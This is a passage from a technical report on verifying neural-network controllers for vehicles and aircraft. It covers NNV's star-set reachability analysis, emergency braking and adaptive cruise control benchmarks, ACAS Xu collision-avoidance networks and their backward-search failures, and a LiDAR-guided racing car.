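Musau concludes that the approach is feasible, though with "varying degrees of efficacy". These results give little support for that conclusion, since a program that ignores other cars did better on two of the three tracks. They also do not show whether the predictions, the dividing lines or the controller caused the problem, so the planner's failure is not evidence against the monitor, which uses its predictions differently.

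### Learned racing at higher speeds

The monitor experiments tested speeds only up to 1.5 metres per second, which is slow for this type of car. Musau and colleagues note that F1/10 races usually take place on tracks with laps of 30 to 50 metres and at least 3 metres between the walls, where cars can go much faster. More recent learned controllers have raced real cars against strong competition.

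In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained a controller entirely in simulation and ran it on a real car without further training. On a 17-metre track, its fastest lap beat a leading model-predictive controller's by 0.078 seconds and an expert human driver's by 0.286 seconds. The driver had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars.

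Czechmanowski and colleagues' controller transferred to the real car far better than most of the Vanderbilt networks did. They fitted a detailed simulator, including the forces on the tyres, to 36 minutes of recorded driving, and varied its physical constants at random during training so that the controller would not depend on exact values. More variation in tyre grip kept the car closer to the track but made its laps slower, a trade-off similar to the monitor's. The car raced alone, and a motion-capture system supplied its position, so the experiment did not test sensing or overtaking.

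Siegert and colleagues trained their controller on the real car and let it command speeds of up to 10 metres per second. After 40 to 60 minutes of training across four tracks, the controller needed 15 more minutes on an unfamiliar track to beat one of the leading conventional controllers in the competition.

The Vanderbilt monitor would need substantial changes to supervise such a car. At 10 metres per second, a car travels half a metre between commands and 10 metres within the one-second horizon, which is most of a lap of the Vanderbilt track. The monitor's model is normally accurate only up to 5 metres per second. Even if the car could brake at 5 metres per second squared, the highest acceleration Czechmanowski and colleagues recorded, it would need two seconds to stop. The monitor would therefore need a more complicated model and would have to predict at least two seconds ahead.

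## Verifying adaptive cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance

The lab's studies of cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance mainly analyse neural networks before deployment. None of them includes a monitor that can hand control to a safety controller. The aircraft system switches between five neural networks during flight, but it chooses each one based on the last turn it advised, not on a prediction of danger.

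The racing-car monitor assumes that a command stays the same for one second. Closed-loop verification instead calculates how the network will respond as the vehicle moves. This takes far more computing, which is possible because it is done before the vehicle is on the road.

### One step of the loop

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, describe the lab's open-source verification tool. To analyse a vehicle with a neural network controller, NNV repeats four steps:

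1. It starts with a set of states the vehicle might be in, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. It passes the whole set through the network to find every command the network could issue.
3. It applies those commands to a model of the vehicle to find every state possible at the next control step.
4. It tests the result against the safety condition and begins again from the new set.

If the vehicle's equations are linear, the third step is X_(k+1) = A·X_k + B·U_k, where X_k is the set of states at step k, U_k is the set of commands, and the matrices A and B describe how the vehicle moves.

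If no set violates the safety condition, the system is safe for the period analysed. If one does, it may be a false alarm, so NNV runs random simulations to look for a real violation. If it finds one, the verdict is "unsafe"; otherwise, it is "unknown" or "uncertain".

### Star sets

NNV represents most of these sets as stars. A star is the set of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m whose coefficients α satisfy the linear constraints Cα ≤ d. Here c is the star's centre and v₁ to v_m are its basis vectors. Each layer of a network first multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. This step changes only a star's centre and basis vectors, so it is quick to compute.

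The layer then applies an activation function. The usual one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units and the star has centre (1, 3), one vector (2, 1), and a coefficient α between −1 and 1. The first unit's input is 1 + 2α, which is negative when α is below −0.5, so the star splits into two:

- For α from −0.5 to 1, nothing changes except the constraint.
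- For α from −1 to −0.5, the first coordinate becomes zero. The new star has centre (0, 3) and vector (0, 1).

The second unit's input is 3 + α, which is always positive, so it causes no split. But every unit whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of stars.

Stars also preserve the connection between a state and the command it produces. Suppose a car's speed is 30 + α metres per second, with α again between −1 and 1, and the network commands an acceleration of −α. After half a second the speed is 30 + 0.5α, so its range has narrowed from between 29 and 31 to between 29.5 and 30.5. A method that stores speed and acceleration as separate ranges would predict a wider range, 28.5 to 31.5, because it would combine the highest speed with the strongest acceleration, which the network never does.

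The exact method keeps every star, and their number can grow at each step. A faster method encloses all the stars in one box before the next step. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) compared the two on an emergency braking system in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. For 50 steps, the exact method took 831 seconds and the faster one took 104, with almost identical results. Two older methods that lost the connection between states and commands were useless after two steps.

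### Emergency braking and cruise control

In the braking study, a network trained by reinforcement learning has to stop a car before it reaches a stationary vehicle. It must always leave enough time to avoid a collision by braking fully. For each 10-metre range of starting distances, the group searched for the highest speed at which it could prove that the network met this requirement. That speed was 26 metres per second at 90 to 100 metres, but only 4 metres per second at 10 to 20 metres. By the study's formula, full braking can stop a car travelling at almost 16 metres per second within 10 metres. So at short range and speeds above 4 metres per second, either the network braked too gently or too late, or it braked well enough but the method could not prove it.

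The search covered 50 steps of one-fifteenth of a second, or 3.3 seconds. In one simulated run from 25.6 metres per second, the network took 8.5 seconds to stop the car, 1.9 metres short of the obstacle. The proof therefore covers only the first part of such a stop. Full braking would still prevent a collision at that point, but the proof does not show that the network will brake hard enough.

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed unless it gets too close to the car in front. The safe-distance rule requires a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the minimum gap is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 metres. A run that breaks this rule counts as unsafe even if the cars never touch.

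Each car has three variables, its position x, speed v and acceleration γ:

- ẋ = v
- v̇ = γ
- γ̇ = −2γ + 2a − μv²

Here a is the acceleration command from the controller or driver, and μ is a friction constant of 0.0001. The actual acceleration follows the command with a lag of about half a second. The network outputs a new command every tenth of a second.

In the 2019 scenario, the following car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the lead car at 32 to 32.2, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres. The lead driver then commands a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's 20-metre range of starting positions into ten slices and analysed the next five seconds for each of four network sizes.

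| Network | Neurons | Slices proved safe | Time per slice (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 | 60 | 9 of 10 | 210–265 |
| 5 layers of 20 | 100 | 10 of 10 | 289–360 |
| 7 layers of 20 | 140 | 7 of 10 | 393–598 |
| 10 layers of 20 | 200 | 5 of 10 | 1,762–3,852 |

The remaining slices were uncertain, but random simulations found no violations in them. The two larger networks may therefore be just as safe and only harder to analyse.

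The test is also easy. According to the equations, if the following car held its speed at 30.2 metres per second, the gap after five seconds would still be at least 67 metres, well above the 52.3 metres the rule requires. The proof shows that the network does nothing dangerous in that time, such as speeding up, but it does not show that the network brakes when it has to.

In the 2020 paper, Tran and colleagues tested a network with five layers of 20 neurons in a harder scenario. The gap starts at 59 to 62 metres, the lead car is usually the slower one, and its driver asks for a deceleration of 5. They divided the lead car's starting speed into six slices between 24 and 30 metres per second. With a linear model that leaves out friction, they proved the system safe for the three slices above 27 and found violations in the three below it, taking 84 seconds in total. With friction included, all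 six slices were unsafe and each took about five minutes.

Tran and colleagues found this surprising. They explain that the network was trained on the linear model and performed poorly when the model changed. But at 30 metres per second, friction slows a car by only 0.045 metres per second squared, which changes its position by less than half a metre over five seconds. Friction also slows the faster car behind more than the one in front, which should slightly widen the gap. If friction is responsible, the network's output must have changed sharply in response to tiny differences in its inputs. Another difference between the two models could be the cause.

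Cruise control has since become a standard benchmark. Johnson helps run an annual friendly competition between verification tools, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Its cruise control benchmark uses the easier 2019 scenario and a network with five layers of 20 neurons. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved the system safe in 3.2 seconds. In 2019, NNV took about 51 minutes for all ten slices, but it ran on a different computer and used CORA's older methods for the cars' motion. NNV was not among the four tools in the 2026 competition, but the lab is still developing it, and *NNV3* (2026) extends it to new kinds of network and applications.

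A proof that a system is safe for five seconds does not establish that it is safe after that. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, avoid this limit by reasoning about the equations with logic instead of computing reachable sets step by step. They prove that, in a formal model of safe driving, a car on a single-lane highway will never hit the car ahead or behind, however long the trip, even if reaction times and braking force vary. When they compared this model with the simulator in which the network had trained, they found inconsistencies and numerous counterexamples.

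### Compressing an aircraft's collision-avoidance tables

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems intended to replace the one airliners use now. ACAS Xu advises the aircraft carrying it, called the ownship, on how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. It aims to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which the two come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

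The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories. Four are turns to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second), and the fifth is "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

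The collision avoidance system's designers calculated the best advisory in advance for 120 million combinations of inputs and stored the advisories' scores in tables. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, report that the original tables took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores barely changed cut this to about 2 gigabytes, which may still be too much for the certified computers on an unmanned aircraft. Neural networks that approximate the tables need only about 5 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

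These networks are an early prototype, but they have become one of the most popular tests for verification tools. Most of the work concerns single decisions by single networks. One well-known property requires the network to advise a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The 2020 NNV paper checked this property for all 45 networks. In about 23 minutes, the exact star method proved that it holds for 42 and fails for three. The faster star method took 52 seconds but proved the property for only 29 networks.

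A network can have this property and still allow a collision, because the turn may come too late or the next advisory may reverse it. To rule out a collision, the analysis must cover the motion of both aircraft throughout the encounter.

### Ten encounters proved safe

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did this for ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. In such encounters the system uses only five of its networks, and the previous advisory determines which one it uses next. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the ownship receives a new advisory every two seconds and follows it exactly. In nine encounters the aircraft travel in roughly the same direction, with the intruder approaching from one side or one aircraft overtaking the other. In the tenth they meet head-on. All ten encounters would end in a collision if neither aircraft turned.

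The ownship can start anywhere in an area 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long. The networks may give different advisories for different parts of this area, so the analysis has to follow several possible trajectories. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reduced the work by recording which advisory belonged to which set of positions. In their example, with two possible advisories at each step, this cuts the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512.

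Two tools, NNV and Stanley Bak's nnenum, proved the ownship safe in all ten encounters. NNV averaged 39 hours per encounter and nnenum averaged less than three minutes, making it about 800 times faster. The tools produced different results for some advisories in two encounters. In simulations of one of these, the ownship's sideways position differed by an average of 243 feet between the tools. The group suggests that small numerical differences built up. Both tools showed the aircraft far apart, so the differences did not affect the safety result.

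Each of the ten encounters fixes the speeds of both aircraft and the intruder's starting position, so the ten do not cover every way two aircraft can meet. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not intend complete coverage.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran's *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) attempted complete coverage. They allowed the ownship any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder any speed up to 1,200, from any direction, in level flight or with the altitude gap closing. They also assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns by the ownship and an intruder that never turns, all of which favoured the system.

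Bak and Tran divide all possible near mid-air collisions into 1.27 million groups and work backwards, calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. To find which advisories were possible there, they round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid and run the networks on the rounded values. This avoids analysing the inside of a network, so the method works for networks of any size or design. The program continues backwards until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. In the second case, it has found a route from a normal start to a collision, which they then replay without rounding.

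The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship, which turns as soon as the system detects the intruder but cannot get away in time. In another, the ownship is already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turns it back into the intruder's path. As Bak and Tran point out, designers often judge such systems by how much they reduce the total number of collisions in simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

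Random testing finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near mid-air collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude. When the altitude gap was closing, most batches of 1.5 million had none. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, no failure involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

The researchers proved safety for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. It applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, so the system on an aircraft would have to round its inputs too. The original system, without rounding, could fail at 964 feet per second.

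The ten proofs cover other starting conditions, so the failures do not contradict them. But the failures show that one can conclude little about the whole system from a few verified encounters. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed the full problem as a shared benchmark, but it is not among the 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition.

The competition instead uses VerticalCAS, a simpler system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The ownship, the aircraft receiving the advice, is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below, 25 seconds before their paths meet. It must stay more than 100 feet above the intruder for the next ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report CORA's results for eight cases, which combine four rates of descent with two strengths of pilot response. CORA proved three cases safe and found violations in the other five,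 each in less than a quarter of a second.

These violations are weak evidence about the networks. In four of the five, the ownship starts out descending at 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. Even if it immediately accelerated upward at a third of gravitational acceleration, the most the benchmark allows, it would come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude from at least some of the permitted starting heights, so no network could pass. A violation is also not yet a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally at that point.

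### Verifying a racing car in advance

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) at the University of Pennsylvania applied closed-loop verification to the F1/10 car itself. In *Case Study*, they trained networks to steer it through a right-angled corner in a hallway using LiDAR. They tried to prove that the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, wherever it started in a 20-centimetre strip. The car's equations were almost the same as those in the Vanderbilt monitor, and its top speed was about 2.4 metres per second.

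The hardest part was predicting the LiDAR readings the network would receive. Near a corner, a small change in the car's position can make a ray hit a different wall, and the analysis has to follow each possibility separately. Calculations for the network took only about a tenth of the time. The real sensor has 1,081 rays, but the tool, Verisig, could handle only about 40. With 21 rays, it verified seven of twelve networks, but it had to divide the starting strip into 40 to 100 pieces, each of which took 1 to 2.5 hours.

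Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car ten times with each of these twelve networks. After they covered most of the reflective surfaces in the hallway, about 90% of runs were safe. They conclude that verification is associated with safe driving when the LiDAR works as modelled. But the seven verified networks were safe in 91% of runs, almost the same as the 90% for the other five.

With the reflective surfaces uncovered, the verified networks were safe in 67% of runs and the others in 58%. One verified network had no safe runs out of ten, and another had only two. Reflections made some walls look like open space, which the LiDAR model did not allow for. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes by adding similar faults to the simulator, but they could not train a network that coped with the faults.
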